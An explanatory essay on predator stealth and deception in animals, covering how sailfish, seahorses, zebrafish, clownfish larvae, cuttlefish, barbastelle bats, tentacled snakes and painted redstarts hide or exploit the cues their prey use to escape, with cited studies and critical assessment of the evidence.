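Domenici and colleagues argue that the sailfish's long, tapered bill lets it attack at high speed without alarming its prey early. As with the humpback, the widest part of the body is some way behind the part that reaches the prey first.

To see how much this could help, imagine a predator 20 cm wide that attacks an anchovy at 5 m/s. Its widest part reaches the anchovy's average threshold at a distance of 77 cm. If the predator is blunt, the fish then has 154 milliseconds before contact. If the widest part is 50 cm behind the tip of the snout, the tip is only 27 cm away at that point and arrives in 54 milliseconds, slightly less than the 61 milliseconds an anchovy needs to react.

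Domenici and colleagues cite earlier work on the sailfish and report no new test. Sailfish also use the bill as a weapon against schooling fish, so it could have evolved for striking prey and only reduce looming as a by-product. The evidence supports the claim that the bill changes the image prey see, but doesn't show why the bill evolved.

A narrow head also helps against prey that detect moving water. A swimming fish pushes water ahead of it in a bow wave. *Prey fish escape by sensing the bow wave of a predator* reports that zebrafish larvae fled from a robotic predator in the dark, apparently because they felt its bow wave. Copepods, tiny crustaceans that many fish eat, feel bow waves with sensitive hairs on their antennae. Because a copepod drifts with the water around it, it can feel a difference in water speed between one side of its body and the other more easily than the movement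 itself. This difference is called deformation. If the speed changes by 1 mm/s over 1 mm, the deformation rate is 1 per second.

Right whales and bowhead whales filter copepods from the water while swimming too slowly to set off the copepods' escape response, according to *Scaling of maneuvering performance in baleen whales*. Swimming slowly works for a predator with an enormous mouth, but a small fish hunting a single copepod has to get very close and then strike faster than the copepod can jump away.

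Seahorses are poor swimmers, but they are very good at hiding their approach. Science News' *Odd head of seahorse cloaks its sneak attacks* reports that Brad Gemmell, Jian Sheng and Edward Buskey measured water movement around seahorses' heads and found that a zone above the front of the snout stays calm as the seahorse approaches. The small mouth is at the end of a long snout, away from the thicker part of the head that disturbs the water most, so the seahorse can come within about 1 mm of a copepod. It then strikes in less than a millisecond, while the copepod needs 2 to 3 milliseconds to respond, according to University of Texas at Austin's *Seahorse Heads Have a ‘No Wake Zone’ That’s Made for Catching Prey*.

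Seahorses caught copepods in 90% of their attempts, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The stealthy seahorse* (2013), and Smithsonian Magazine's *The Seahorse's Odd Shape Makes It a Weapon of Stealth* gives 94% once the copepod was in range. Both figures reflect the speed of the strike as well as stealth. The strike may also beat the copepod's reaction by less than the press accounts suggest. *A power amplification dyad in seahorses* (2023) found that the mouth took 2.5 milliseconds to open fully, about as long as a copepod takes to react. It also found that seahorses suck in water eight times as fast as their mouth size would predict, which must help too.

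If slender shapes evolved for stealth, they should be common among fish that ambush their prey. *The invisible fish* (Kogan, Pacholak and colleagues, 2015) simulated the water around rigid models of several such fish, with rainbow trout for comparison. The study counted water as disturbed if its speed differed from the current's by at least 1%. Garfish, gar and the extinct ambush predator *Saurichthys* disturbed little water, much less than trout did. The slender fish belong to separate branches of the family tree, so similar shapes seem to have evolved several times.

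Slender bodies also tend to have low drag, so they could have evolved because they make swimming easier, whether or not they help fish approach prey. This explanation is less complete because selection for easy swimming need not produce a stealthy fish. The trout also has very low drag, yet it disturbs a lot of water. Pike disturbed more water than any other fish in the comparison, but they are successful ambush predators because they accelerate so quickly that the warning does the prey little good. In an earlier experiment that Kogan and colleagues cite, only 15% of the minnows that pike attacked tried to escape.

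### Suction that cancels a bow wave

Zebrafish have blunter heads than seahorses, so they cannot rely on shape to hide their approach. Instead, they suck in water at about the speed they swim forward, as Gemmell explained to Scientific American (*Why Seahorses Are Shaped like Horses*). Water that would otherwise pile up ahead of the fish flows into its mouth.

Gemmell, Adhikari and Longmire (2014), in *Volumetric quantification of fluid flow*, measured the water flow around live zebrafish hunting copepods. They filmed drifting particles from several angles under infrared light, which the animals could not see, and worked out the flow in three dimensions. As the fish approached, their suction kept the disturbance at the copepod below the level that makes it flee.

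A calculation in *Volumetric Velocity Measurement of Aquatic Predator-Prey Interactions* (Adhikari, 2013) shows why a fish that approaches slowly might still need suction to catch a copepod. In the model, the deformation a fish causes in the water rises in proportion to its speed and falls with the cube of the distance. If a copepod flees at a deformation rate of 5 per second, a fish approaching at 3 cm/s can bring its mouth within 1.6 mm before the copepod flees, compared with 7.3 mm at 50 cm/s. But even from 1.6 mm, a lunge at 25 cm/s takes 6.5 milliseconds, and a copepod can jump about 2 milliseconds after it feels the lunge begin. A lunge at 55 cm/s, the top speed in one of Adhikari's filmed captures, would still take about 3 milliseconds.

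Suction can close this gap if the fish gets the amount right. Chang, Hartline and colleagues (2022), in *Larval fish counteract ram and suction to capture evasive prey*, modelled the strike of a young clownfish. They treated the head as a sphere moving through the water and the mouth as a point that draws water in. The deformation rate at the copepod is then

$$\left|\,-\frac{3Ua^3}{x^4}+\frac{M}{2\pi y^3}\,\right|$$

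where *U* is the fish's speed, *a* is half the width of its head, *M* is the volume of water that it sucks in per second, *x* is the distance from the copepod to the centre of the head, and *y* is the distance from the copepod to the mouth. The first term is the bow wave, which squeezes the water along the line of attack. The second is the suction, which stretches it. If the two terms are equal, the copepod feels nothing.

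The balance is hard to keep because the suction and the bow wave change at different rates as the fish gets closer, and too much suction also warns the copepod. For the model's standard clownfish, which has a head 1.4 mm wide and a mouth 0.5 mm in front of it, the suction that exactly cancels the bow wave when the copepod is 0.8 mm away is more than three times too strong at 0.4 mm if the fish's speed stays the same.

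In two of Chang and colleagues' simulated strikes, a difference of 1.4 milliseconds in when the copepod noticed the strike decided whether it escaped. In both, the fish accelerated at 63 m/s² from 0.8 mm away, and the copepod noticed when the deformation rate passed 1 per second, then needed 3 milliseconds to jump. With gentle suction, it noticed after 2.3 milliseconds, and the mouth reached it before it could jump. With 60% more suction, it noticed after 0.9 milliseconds and escaped. A fish that used no suction would have to accelerate at about 178 m/s² to succeed from the same distance, whereas real larvae of different ages averaged 36 to 57 m/s².

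This stealth requires time as well as coordination. A young clownfish can take a hundred times as long to approach a copepod as to strike at it. Adhikari points out that the copepod may wander off in the meantime, or flee because of some other disturbance.

The cancellation is well established for zebrafish approaching their prey, but whether it determines the outcome of an attack is less certain. Adhikari compared one successful zebrafish lunge with one that failed and found no obvious difference between the flows around the fish. The copepod that was caught had jumped towards the fish's path at up to 0.32 m/s, and the one that escaped had jumped away from it at up to 0.5 m/s. Two attacks are too few to settle this, but in these two the direction and speed of the jump seem to have mattered more than the suction.

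The evidence for clownfish has a different weakness. Chang and colleagues measured only successful strikes in which the copepod never tried to escape. Many of these strikes fell close to the combination of speed and suction that the model favours, but it's impossible to know whether failed strikes did too. The model also fits the captures only if the copepods were much less sensitive than most experiments suggest. At thresholds below 1 per second, the benefit of cancellation nearly disappears. Chang and colleagues say that experiments on live larvae still have to confirm the benefit.

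Researchers have measured how suction cancels the bow wave, at least in zebrafish, but they have so far only inferred what it evolved to do. Most fish that feed by suction use it to pull prey into the mouth, and cancelling the bow wave could be a by-product. Chang and colleagues argue that stealth is the main role of suction in the youngest clownfish, whose suction is so weak that the copepod hardly moves towards the mouth. But this weak suction might also be just an early stage of the stronger suction that older larvae rely on.

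Turbulent water can hide a fish's approach without any effort by the fish. Adhikari filmed blennies, small reef fish, hunting copepods in a current. In smooth flow, a blenny began its lunge 4 to 5 mm from the copepod. In the turbulence behind a cylinder, one came within about 2 mm before lunging, apparently because the turbulence hid its bow wave. The copepod still escaped because the sudden lunge was detectable even in the turbulence.

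### Stripes that drown out the looming

The broadclub cuttlefish creates its own visual disturbance as it approaches a crab. It turns its head white, stretches six arms forward in a cone and holds the other two out to the sides with their flat surfaces facing the crab. Dark stripes then travel down its head and arms until it strikes. In *Stealth and deception*, Santon, Troscianko and colleagues (2025) tested whether the stripes add so much downward motion that the crab fails to notice the cuttlefish growing larger in its view.

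The experiment began with 55 shore crabs from the coast near Bristol, in south-west England. A magnet glued to each crab's back held it in place while it walked on a floating styrofoam ball in front of a monitor. Grey ellipses expanded on the monitor over 10 seconds, until they filled about 53° of the crab's view vertically and 74° horizontally. Some ellipses were plain, some had stationary dark stripes, and some had stripes that moved downwards at four per second. Each kind came in five levels of contrast with the background. Every crab saw all of them in random order, along with a blank grey screen used to measure how often crabs reacted when no ellipse appeared. Whoever scored the videos did not know which image the crab had seen, and looked for reactions such as freezing, suddenly speeding up or tucking in the legs.

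At high contrast, the crabs were less likely to react to the ellipse with moving stripes than to either of the others. Since one of the others had stationary stripes, a broken-up outline alone does not explain the result, and the stripes have to move. The experiment did not include stripes that moved upwards or sideways, so it can't show whether downward motion is special or whether any strong motion would have the same effect.

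To see how cuttlefish use the display in the wild, divers in Indonesia offered them live crabs on cotton threads and used a pair of cameras to film 28 hunts by at least 17 animals. Santon and colleagues reconstructed each approach in three dimensions from the two views. The cuttlefish covered a little over half of the distance quickly and without stripes. They began the display at an average of 98 cm from the crab and slowed to about 8 cm/s.

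Slowing down would not fool every crab. An object 20 cm wide that started 2.3 m away would pass the 7° threshold of Oliva and Tomsic's crabs when it was about 96 cm away, whatever its speed, well before it reached them.

The stripes passed at an average of 2.2 per second, and faster when the cuttlefish approached faster. An approach 5.9 cm/s faster went with 0.5 more stripes per second (95% interval 0.31 to 0.72). This link would be expected if the stripes serve to cover the looming, because a faster approach produces more of it. The size of the crab and the size and sex of the cuttlefish made little difference. Santon and colleagues call the link between speed and stripe rate causal, based on a statistical model that adjusts for the other measured traits. But they did not control how fast the cuttlefish swam, so something unmeasured, such as how motivated an animal was to hunt, could have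 raised both speed and stripe rate.

Finally, Santon and colleagues estimated what a crab would see. They filmed more hunts from close to the crab's position, blurred the videos to match crab vision and ran them through a standard model of motion detection. For comparison, they used the cuttlefish's "leaf" display, in which it holds the same posture but turns olive green and shows no stripes. They measured how closely the motion aligned on a scale from 0, when motion in different directions cancels out, as in an evenly expanding image, to 1, when everything moves the same way.

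| Image | Alignment of motion |
|---|---|
| Plain ellipse on the monitor | 0 |
| Ellipse with stationary stripes | 0.09 |
| Ellipse with moving stripes | 0.92 |
| Wild cuttlefish, leaf display | 0.09 |
| Wild cuttlefish, moving stripes | 0.56 |

In the wild hunts, the moving stripes also produced nine times as much overall motion as the leaf display. The cuttlefish still expands in the crab's view, but most of the motion the crab sees is downward. The cuttlefish's posture helps too, because holding its arms out flat gives it long horizontal edges, so most of the expansion is up and down even without stripes.

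The table also shows that the stripes in the laboratory images moved almost twice as fast as the average in the wild, and much more uniformly. The real display might therefore reduce a crab's reactions by less than the images did.

Inward motion inhibits the fruit fly's LPLC2 cells, which suggests one way the display could work. Stripes travelling down the cuttlefish move towards the centre of its image in the upper half and away from it in the lower half, so a cell like this should respond weakly. Crabs may have different visual circuits, and Santon and colleagues' motion model does not represent particular neurons.

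Of the examples in this section, the passing stripes are the most likely to have evolved to hide an approach. A whale's bulk, a sailfish's bill and a fish's suction have other obvious uses. The stripes appear only in the last part of a hunt, keep pace with the speed of the attack and reduce the reactions of crabs that have probably never seen the display. There is no comparison of how many crabs cuttlefish catch with and without the stripes. It would need care, because cuttlefish choose between the striped and leaf displays, perhaps according to how difficult the hunt is. Domenici and colleagues suggest that the changing bars and stripes of sailfish, marlin and tuna might also hide attacks, but they don't test the idea.

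The result is also limited because British shore crabs are not the broadclub cuttlefish's natural prey. That made them suitable for testing whether the display works on an animal with no experience of it, but crabs that live alongside the cuttlefish could have learned or evolved to recognise it as a threat. The stripes hide the expansion by adding a strong, regular motion that few other things in the sea are likely to produce. A crab that fled from that motion would have a cue at least as easy to detect as the expansion would be without the stripes. Santon and colleagues leave open whether any natural prey does this, and no study has yet shown that any does.

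## Moths that hear bats and bats that call quietly

Many moths have ears that pick up bats' echolocation calls, so a bat searching for insects also warns them. A bat can weaken this cue by calling more quietly, but its echoes also get fainter, so it has to come closer to find prey. Calling quietly helps the bat if the distance at which moths can hear it shrinks faster than the distance at which it can detect them.

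### An ear with a handful of cells

A moth's ear is a thin membrane connected to between one and four sensory cells, depending on the family (ter Hofstede and Ratcliffe, 2016, *Evolutionary escalation*). All the cells in an ear respond to the same frequencies, so a moth can't tell one pitch from another. But the cells differ in sensitivity, so when the most sensitive one is firing as fast as it can, a less sensitive one can still register that a sound is getting louder. Together they cover a range 40 to 60 decibels wide, which means the loudest sounds in it have 100 to 1,000 times the pressure of the faintest. Loudness should therefore give the moth some idea of how far away a bat is.

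Having so few cells may even help, because a reflex depends more on a fast warning than a detailed one. Insects that use their ears only to detect bats have 1 to 32 cells per ear, and those that also use them for other purposes have 60 to 150.

The moth's shift from turning away to diving suits the way an attack develops. A moth can usually hear a loud bat before the bat can hear the moth's echo, so a slight turn may take it out of the bat's path unnoticed. Once the bat has detected it, the moth has to rely on being more agile, and a loop, spiral or dive can carry it out of the bat's beam of sound. Biologists often suggest that in moths with two auditory cells, the more sensitive cell triggers the turn and the other triggers the dive, but ter Hofstede and Ratcliffe note that nobody has tested this. The nervous system might instead count the spikes from both cells. Nakano and Mason found,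 however, that the lucerne moth flies erratically even in response to the quiet calls of distant bats.

Moths also change how readily they react to bats. Males that smell a female respond less, as expected if they have more to lose by fleeing. Moths that no longer need this response can lose it over generations. In French Polynesia, where there are no bats, native moths hear high frequencies poorly, and most of the species tested no longer react to these sounds.

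A moth's hearing protects it only against predators that call. *Do the evolutionary interactions between moths and bats promote niche partitioning* compared the diets of bats and night-hunting birds in the same area. The birds, especially flammulated owls and common poorwills, ate eared moths more often than the bats did. The birds hunt by sight, so they make no echolocation calls for the moths to hear.

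### Why a hunting bat has to call

Bats can fly without calling. For *Silence and reduced echolocation during flight are associated with social behaviors* (2021), Corcoran, Weller and colleagues attached small sound recorders to wild male hoary bats in California and recovered ten of the recorders. Of the 997 ten-second recordings made in flight, 155 contained at least five seconds with no detectable call. Another 55 consisted mainly of "micro calls", which are unusually short and quiet.

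But the bats in the recordings made loud search calls before every "feeding buzz", the rapid burst of calls that ends an attack on an insect. Corcoran and colleagues examined 25 buzzes that began more than three seconds into a recording. None of those recordings contained a silence longer than three seconds, and only one contained micro calls. By contrast, 13 of 24 similar recordings of bats chasing each other included silence or micro calls. The bats seem to go quiet to avoid rivals.

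This is observational evidence from males in the mating season, and some of the silent bats may not have been hungry, but the physics supports the same conclusion. A call of 75 dB, about the faintest that the recorders could reliably detect, would reveal a tree from no more than 1.5 m away, and an insect would have to be even closer. Bats hunting in open air typically call at 120 to 140 dB, measured 10 cm from the mouth. Even so, *Echolocating Bats Cry Out Loud to Detect Their Prey* estimated that the loudest species it studied would detect a large moth at only 9 m.

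The calls are an index because a bat that hides them completely can't find its prey. The main exceptions are gleaners, bats that pick prey off leaves or the ground and can listen for the sounds it makes. Most bats that hunt flying insects have to call, but they can change how loudly they do it.

### Telling an attack from a passing bat

A moth that fled from every bat call would waste much of the night, since many of the bats it hears are after something else. *Optimal Predator Risk Assessment by the Sonar-Jamming Arctiine Moth Bertholdia trigona* (Corcoran, Wagner and Conner, 2013) studied how one tiger moth distinguishes those bats from the ones that are after it. The moth defends itself by diving while making bursts of ultrasonic clicks, which disrupt a bat's echolocation. The clicks are easy to record, so researchers can use them to tell when the moth starts to defend itself.

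A searching bat makes about 7 to 12 calls per second. When it detects an insect, it gradually shortens the gaps between calls and points its beam of sound at the target. In the final buzz it makes about 160 calls per second. To find out what this sounds like to a moth, Corcoran and colleagues tethered silent moths beside a tiny microphone in an Arizona forest and filmed wild bats with three infrared cameras. They compared five attacks on the tethered moths with nine attacks on other moths flying nearby.

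Loudness separated attacks on the tethered moth from attacks on a neighbour well, but only after the search phase. A randomly chosen call from an attack on the tethered moth was louder when it arrived than one from an attack on a neighbour 72% of the time for search calls, 97% for approach calls and 99.7% for calls in the buzz. Chance would give 50%. A moth near the target also hears the calls speed up, but it doesn't hear them get louder, because the bat has aimed its beam elsewhere. A moth can therefore tell that it is the target when the calls both speed up and get louder.

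Corcoran and colleagues then played artificial calls to eight *B. trigona* in a sound chamber. The calls grew steadily louder, and the interval between them varied from trial to trial. The moths started clicking at the lowest volume when calls came every 20 to 30 milliseconds, as they do late in a bat's approach. For intervals between 35 and 100 milliseconds, the moths' thresholds matched the volume at which a call with that interval had a 75% chance of coming from a real attack.

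That seems a late point to react, since a false alarm should do a moth much less harm than a missed bat. Moths may wait partly because the next call comes within a fraction of a second, while clicking too early could alert other bats. The 75% depends on the mix of attacks in the sample, so it isn't the chance of danger a wild moth faces.

Three tethered *B. trigona* behaved similarly among wild bats. On average, the loudness and timing of the calls correctly classified 98% of the passes that made the moths click and 93% of those that didn't. The bat's distance and direction of flight did worse, at 90% and 80%. The moths seem to respond to the sound rather than to another sign of an approaching bat. These rates are imprecise, though, because they come from only three moths and a rule fitted to those moths' own responses.

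### What a quieter call does to both ranges

Let *L* be the level of the call in decibels 1 m from the bat, and *d* the distance to the moth in metres. The call loses 20 log₁₀ *d* decibels as it spreads out, so it reaches the moth at *L* − 20 log₁₀ *d*. The echo loses the same amount again on the way back, plus *T* decibels because the moth reflects only part of the sound, so it reaches the bat at *L* − 40 log₁₀ *d* − *T*. *Cryptic Vocal Communication in the Proboscis Bat (Rhynchonycteris naso)* uses an equation of this kind, with an extra term for sound that the air absorbs.

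If the moth can hear sounds above *M* decibels and the bat can hear echoes above *B* decibels, the greatest distances at which each can detect the other are

$$d_{\text{moth}} = 10^{(L-M)/20}, \qquad d_{\text{bat}} = 10^{(L-T-B)/40}$$

Cutting the call by 20 dB divides the distance at which the moth hears the bat by 10, but it divides the distance at which the bat detects the moth by only about 3.2, the square root of 10. Suppose that a moth hears a loud bat at 30 m and the bat detects the moth at 5 m. The moth's range is six times the bat's, so the two ranges become equal, at about 0.8 m, when the bat cuts its call by 40 log₁₀ 6, or about 31 dB. If the bat calls any more quietly, it detects the moth first.

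At short range, a bat can detect a moth before the moth hears it because bats have much better hearing. Ter Hofstede and Ratcliffe put bats' hearing thresholds at 2 to 20 dB and moths' at 20 to 60 dB. The echo loses little intensity on the way back to the bat at short range, but at long range it loses so much that the bat's better hearing can't make up for it.

Air also absorbs ultrasound, and ignoring this can make quiet calls look more effective than they are. If the air removes 1 dB per metre and the starting detection distances are still 30 m for the moth and 5 m for the bat, a 20 dB cut reduces the moth's distance only to about 16 m and the bat's to 2.2 m. The bat would gain the advantage only once both distances had fallen to about 8 cm. But if the bat's starting distance is 20 m, with the same absorption, the two distances become equal at about 11 m, after a 27 dB cut. Whether calling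 quietly helps the bat therefore depends heavily on how well it hears faint echoes.

### The barbastelle's whisper

The western barbastelle, a European bat that catches insects in flight, is the best-studied quiet hunter. In *An aerial-hawking bat uses stealth echolocation to counter moth hearing*, Goerlitz, ter Hofstede and colleagues (2010) tracked the flight paths of wild bats, recorded from moths' auditory nerves and identified prey from DNA in the bats' droppings. The barbastelle's calls were 20 to 40 dB quieter than those of other bats that hunt in the air, which means their amplitude was between a tenth and a hundredth as large.

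Ter Hofstede and Ratcliffe compare the barbastelle with Leisler's bat, which lives in the same places and calls at similar frequencies. At 10 cm, the barbastelle's calls measured about 94 dB and those of Leisler's bat 127 dB. In the field, the moth's ear responded to Leisler's bat from more than 30 m away but to the barbastelle only from about 4 m. Eared moths made up about 85% of the barbastelle's diet, compared with 0 to 56% for Leisler's bat.

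The 94 dB figure is probably too low, because a bat's call is loudest in the direction of its beam and a microphone off to one side underestimates it. In *Bidirectional Echolocation in the Bat Barbastella barbastellus*, Seibert, Koblitz and colleagues (2015) used 16 microphones to record barbastelles leaving their roosts in central France. The calls were about 101 or 102 dB at 10 cm, still roughly 20 to 25 dB below those of comparable bats. Seibert and colleagues used this level to recalculate how far away the barbastelle could detect a large moth.

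| Bat and source of estimate | Moth hears bat | Bat detects moth |
|---|---|---|
| Leisler's bat, ter Hofstede and Ratcliffe | over 30 m | about 20 m |
| Leisler's bat, Seibert and colleagues | 33 m | 9 m |
| Barbastelle, ter Hofstede and Ratcliffe | about 4 m | about 5 m |
| Barbastelle, Seibert and colleagues | 4 m | 3 m |

The moth's distances in both sets come from the same nerve recordings. The bat's distances are calculated, and the two sets differ on which animal hears the other first. In both, the moth loses most of its warning time. At the 5.3 m/s that Seibert and colleagues measured near the roosts, a barbastelle covers 4 m in about three quarters of a second. If the bat detects the moth at 3 m, the moth has about a fifth of a second to get away before it is detected.

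The barbastelle's quiet calls also limit what it can detect. Its range for detecting prey is about a third of that of Leisler's bat, so each call searches only about 1/27 of the volume of air. It detects vegetation ahead at 8 m instead of 23 m. In return, it catches moths that louder bats usually miss.

A bat that called quietly but at constant strength would still become audible to the moth as it approached, because the call would reach the moth 6 dB louder each time the bat halved the distance. Lewanzik and Goerlitz (2018), in *Continued source level reduction during attack in the low-amplitude bat Barbastella barbastellus*, measured how loud the calls are at the moth. They hung live moths from a fishing rod beneath a small microphone and offered them to wild barbastelles in a forest and captive ones in a flight room.

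*How barbastelle bats trick moths that are able to hear their echolocation* (Max Planck Institute for Ornithology, 2018) reports that the bats detected the moths at about 1.6 m. This is less than either distance calculated in the table. The bats then lowered their calls by 4 dB for each halving of distance, and by more than 6 dB during the final buzz, so the sound reaching the moth should have risen by only 2 dB per halving at first and then stopped rising. It never came more than 10 dB above the level at which the moth's ear begins to respond. The less sensitive of this species' two hearing cells needs about 20 dB more than the other, so it probably never fired. If that cell triggers the dive, the calls probably wouldn't have set it off. The moths were tethered and couldn't escape, so Lewanzik and Goerlitz inferred from the sound levels that a free moth would probably not have tried.

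Other bats also lower their calls during an attack, as the barbastelle does. The bats that Corcoran and colleagues filmed attacking silent moths did so, which kept the sound at the moth near 95 dB. *Source level reduction and sonar beam aiming in landing big brown bats* (2011) found that bats approaching a landing platform, with no moth involved, lowered their calls by an average of 7 dB each time the distance halved. This is usually explained as a way to keep echoes from becoming too loud as the bat gets closer. Hiding from the moth would then be a by-product. The barbastelle differs in starting from a quieter level, so it holds the sound at the moth close to the faintest the moth can detect, while most bats hold it at a level a moth hears easily.

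### Did quiet calls evolve to beat moths' ears?

Ter Hofstede and Ratcliffe proposed two tests of whether a bat's trait evolved to overcome insect hearing. The weaker test requires that the bat eat more eared insects than their numbers would predict. The stronger test also requires that there be no other plausible explanation for why the trait arose and persists. The spotted bat calls at about 10 kHz, too low for local moths to hear, while bats of its size usually call at 30 kHz or more. It seems to eat more moths than expected, but it passes only the weaker test because low-pitched calls also travel further, which could also explain the trait.

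In 2016 they thought only the barbastelle passed both tests. They could see no reason for a bat to call quietly in open air except to avoid being heard by moths, since a louder call would let it detect more. They added that researchers still had to work out how loudly the barbastelle's ancestors had called.

The barbastelle's ancestry counts against the arms race explanation. Its ancestors were gleaners that already called quietly, and it kept the quiet calls when it began to hunt in the air. Many gleaners call through the nose, which makes their calls about 20 dB quieter than calls from the mouth. *Evolutionary chance made the barbastelle bat a specialist hunter, says study* (2023) quotes the biologist Lasse Jakobsen, who rejects the idea that the bat became quiet in response to insects. The University of Southern Denmark lists among his co-authors Lewanzik, Goerlitz and Ratcliffe, who had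 helped build the earlier case for stealth.

The barbastelle's tongue fits this history. *Bat Tongues and Foraging* compared 24 species and found that the small projections on part of the barbastelle's tongue resemble those of a gleaner, even though the barbastelle now catches prey in flight.

Gleaners have their own reason to be quiet, because loud echoes from leaves would drown out an insect's faint echoes and rustling. If they call quietly only for this reason, they should call louder in the open. De Framond, Beleyur and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Calibrated microphone array recordings reveal that a gleaning bat emits low-intensity echolocation*, using the brown long-eared bat, a mostly gleaning relative of the barbastelle. They released ten bats near four microphones on a treeless hilltop, and five flew towards the microphones. Their 98 usable calls had a median level of only 92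 dB at 10 cm, fainter than the barbastelle's.

The sample was only five bats released by hand, but the result is hard to explain as an adjustment to the surroundings. De Framond and colleagues think that calling through its nose limits how loud the bat can be. Eared moths still make up about 25 to 40% of its diet, so it may benefit from being quiet without having evolved quietness for that purpose. The greater mouse-eared bat, which calls through its mouth, raises its calls by more than 30 dB when it switches from gleaning to catching insects in the air, so calling loudly in the open is evidently worthwhile for a bat that can do it.

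Bats may call quietly for reasons unrelated to moths' hearing. In *Variability in Echolocation Call Intensity in a Community of Horseshoe Bats*, Schuchmann and Siemers (2010) measured the loudest calls of all five European species in Bulgaria. The Mediterranean horseshoe bat called 10 to 17 dB more quietly than the others. But it calls at about 105 kHz, well above what moths typically hear, so calling quietly should do little to hide it from them. Mehely's horseshoe bat calls at a similar pitch and much more loudly, yet also eats mostly moths. Schuchmann and Siemers therefore consider moth hearing a very unlikely explanation. Their data do not rule out this explanation for the barbastelle, whose calls moths can hear, but quiet calls and a diet of moths are weak evidence that a bat evolved to avoid being heard by its prey.

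The same caution applies to Pallas's long-tongued bat, which lives largely on nectar but also catches insects. Its calls are too faint to trigger moths' auditory cells, according to Queen Mary University of London's *stealth manoeuvre allows nectar bats to target insect prey*. Given the bat's diet, its calls may well be quiet for some reason other than avoiding detection by moths.

The evidence now suggests that the barbastelle's quiet calls originated as a by-product, but it is less clear why the bat has stayed quiet. Barbastelles call quietly even in loud background noise, when a bat able to call louder should do so, which suggests that their anatomy limits them. But Seibert and colleagues concluded that barbastelles alternate between two equally quiet kinds of call, one probably from the nose and one from the mouth. A limit on nasal calls can't by itself explain a quiet call from the mouth.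 Barbastelles may have lost the anatomy for loud calls, or natural selection may favour bats that don't alert moths while checking for branches below.

Goerlitz told National Geographic (2010) that moths were unlikely to respond by evolving more sensitive ears, because harmless sounds such as wind and rustling leaves would then disturb them too. A more sensitive moth would also flee from loud bats that were too far away to be dangerous. If barbastelles are only a small part of the danger moths face, as humpbacks are for anchovies, the extra false alarms could easily harm moths more than the missed bats do.

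To learn why barbastelles call quietly, researchers first need to find out whether they can call loudly. Loud social calls from the mouth would show that they can, and that something else keeps their hunting calls quiet. The desert long-eared bat, another relative, raises its calls by more than 50 dB in the open, but nobody has recorded whether it does so through its nose or its mouth. If it uses its nose, nasal calls in this group need not be quiet. Researchers could also compare barbastelles in places with many and few eared moths. If selection for stealth keeps their calls quiet, the calls should be louder where eared moths are scarce, provided that the populations have been separate for long enough. A fixed anatomical limit would produce no such difference.

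## Snakes and birds that set off the escape response on purpose

Prey that correctly detect an attack can still be caught if their escape response is predictable enough for a predator to exploit. The tentacled snake and a group of insect-eating birds trigger this response themselves and catch prey as they flee, whereas whales, cuttlefish and quiet bats weaken or delay the cue that prey rely on.

### The snake's feint

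The tentacled snake lives in fresh water in Thailand, Cambodia and southern Vietnam, and eats only fish. It lies still with its head and neck bent into a J until a fish swims into the bend. Fish are hard to catch because a sudden disturbance in the water sets off a reflex called the C-start, in which the fish bends into a C and then shoots away. Two giant neurons, one on each side of the brain, control which way the fish turns. If the disturbance comes from the left, the left neuron usually fires first. It makes the muscles on the right contract and blocks those on the left, so the fish turns right.

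The fish starts to bend about 7 milliseconds after the disturbance and completes the C within about 25 milliseconds, roughly the time the snake's jaws take to reach it (Catania 2012, *Evolution of brains and behavior for optimal foraging*). The drawback of this speed is that the fish can't call off the turn once its brain has sent the command, which happens within 1 or 2 milliseconds (Catania, *Tentacled snakes*).

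Kenneth Catania, a biologist at Vanderbilt University, filmed the snakes with a high-speed camera and saw that, just before striking, the snake twitches a point partway down its body, on the opposite side of the fish from its jaws. Recordings from an underwater microphone confirmed that the twitch makes a pressure wave strong enough to set off a C-start. In 120 trials with four snakes, 78% of the fish turned towards the snake's head, according to Vanderbilt University's *Water snake with a unique angle* (2009), and some swam straight into its mouth.

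The fish correctly detects an attack but flees in the wrong direction. Its reflex carries it away from the source of the disturbance, which with most predators means away from the jaws.

The snakes caught 65% of the fish that turned towards the head and 50% of those that turned away, according to *Snakes trick prey for easy meal* (Akst, 2009). This difference is only a rough guide to what the feint achieves, because fish that turned away may have started in different positions, and there was no comparison with snakes that struck without feinting.

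The feint also helps the snake swallow its catch faster. When Catania fed young snakes by hand, they took an average of 15 seconds to swallow a fish presented head first and 63 seconds to swallow one presented tail first. Swallowing quickly gives the snake's own predators less time to notice it.

### Aiming at where the fish will be

If the fish lies at a right angle to the jaws, the feint can only drive it to one side, not into the snake's mouth. The snake feints anyway and strikes where the fish's head is about to be. It has to choose this target before the fish moves, because the strike is too fast to correct.

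Catania (2010), in *Born Knowing*, tested whether snakes have to learn this. He raised newborn snakes on dead fish, then let ten of them strike at a live minnow through a thin plastic sheet, ten times each. The sheet kept them from touching the minnow, so they could not learn from a catch. The feint still passed through the sheet and set off 88 C-starts in 100 strikes. In 74 of these, the minnow turned away from the feint, as the snake's aim required. On average, the middle of the snake's head passed 5.3 mm to the far side of where the minnow's head had been when the strike began.

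Catania then replaced the plastic with glass, which blocked the pressure wave. The minnow never reacted, but two snakes tested this way still struck about 6 mm to the side, aiming for where an escape would have taken it. The test also shows that the fish responds to the sound or movement of the water, not to the sight of the snake.

The rates of 88 and 74 in 100 come from strikes at a single minnow, though Catania later got the same basic result with other minnows and with wild-caught mosquitofish. The first minnow never habituated, even though no strike touched it. A reflex that doesn't fade after false alarms protects a fish from most predators, but it also lets the snake keep using the same trick.

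### Birds that flush insects

The painted redstart, a small songbird whose range includes the mountains of Arizona, hunts insects by making them fly. It spreads its black-and-white wings and tail and pivots from side to side, then chases whatever takes off. Insects that are hard to see on a branch are easy targets in the air. Biologists call this way of hunting flush-pursuit.

The display works because looming is easy to fake. A predator's image has to grow as it approaches its prey, but the predator can also make its image grow without coming closer. As an invented example, suppose that a bird 30 cm from a fly fans its tail from 4 cm wide to 8 cm in a tenth of a second. Its image grows from about 8° to 15°, an average of 76° per second. To produce the same growth without fanning its tail, the bird would have to halve its distance from the fly in that time, by rushing at it at 1.5 m/s.

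*Exploitation of an ancient escape circuit by an avian predator* (2000) describes field tests in which model redstarts approached flies, to find out which parts of the display matter. Models with contrasting patches flushed more flies than plain ones if they also stood out from the background, and movement added to the effect. The real display resembles images that excited looming-sensitive neurons in earlier recordings from flies and locusts. This resemblance is indirect evidence that the birds exploit those neurons, since it relies on those earlier recordings.

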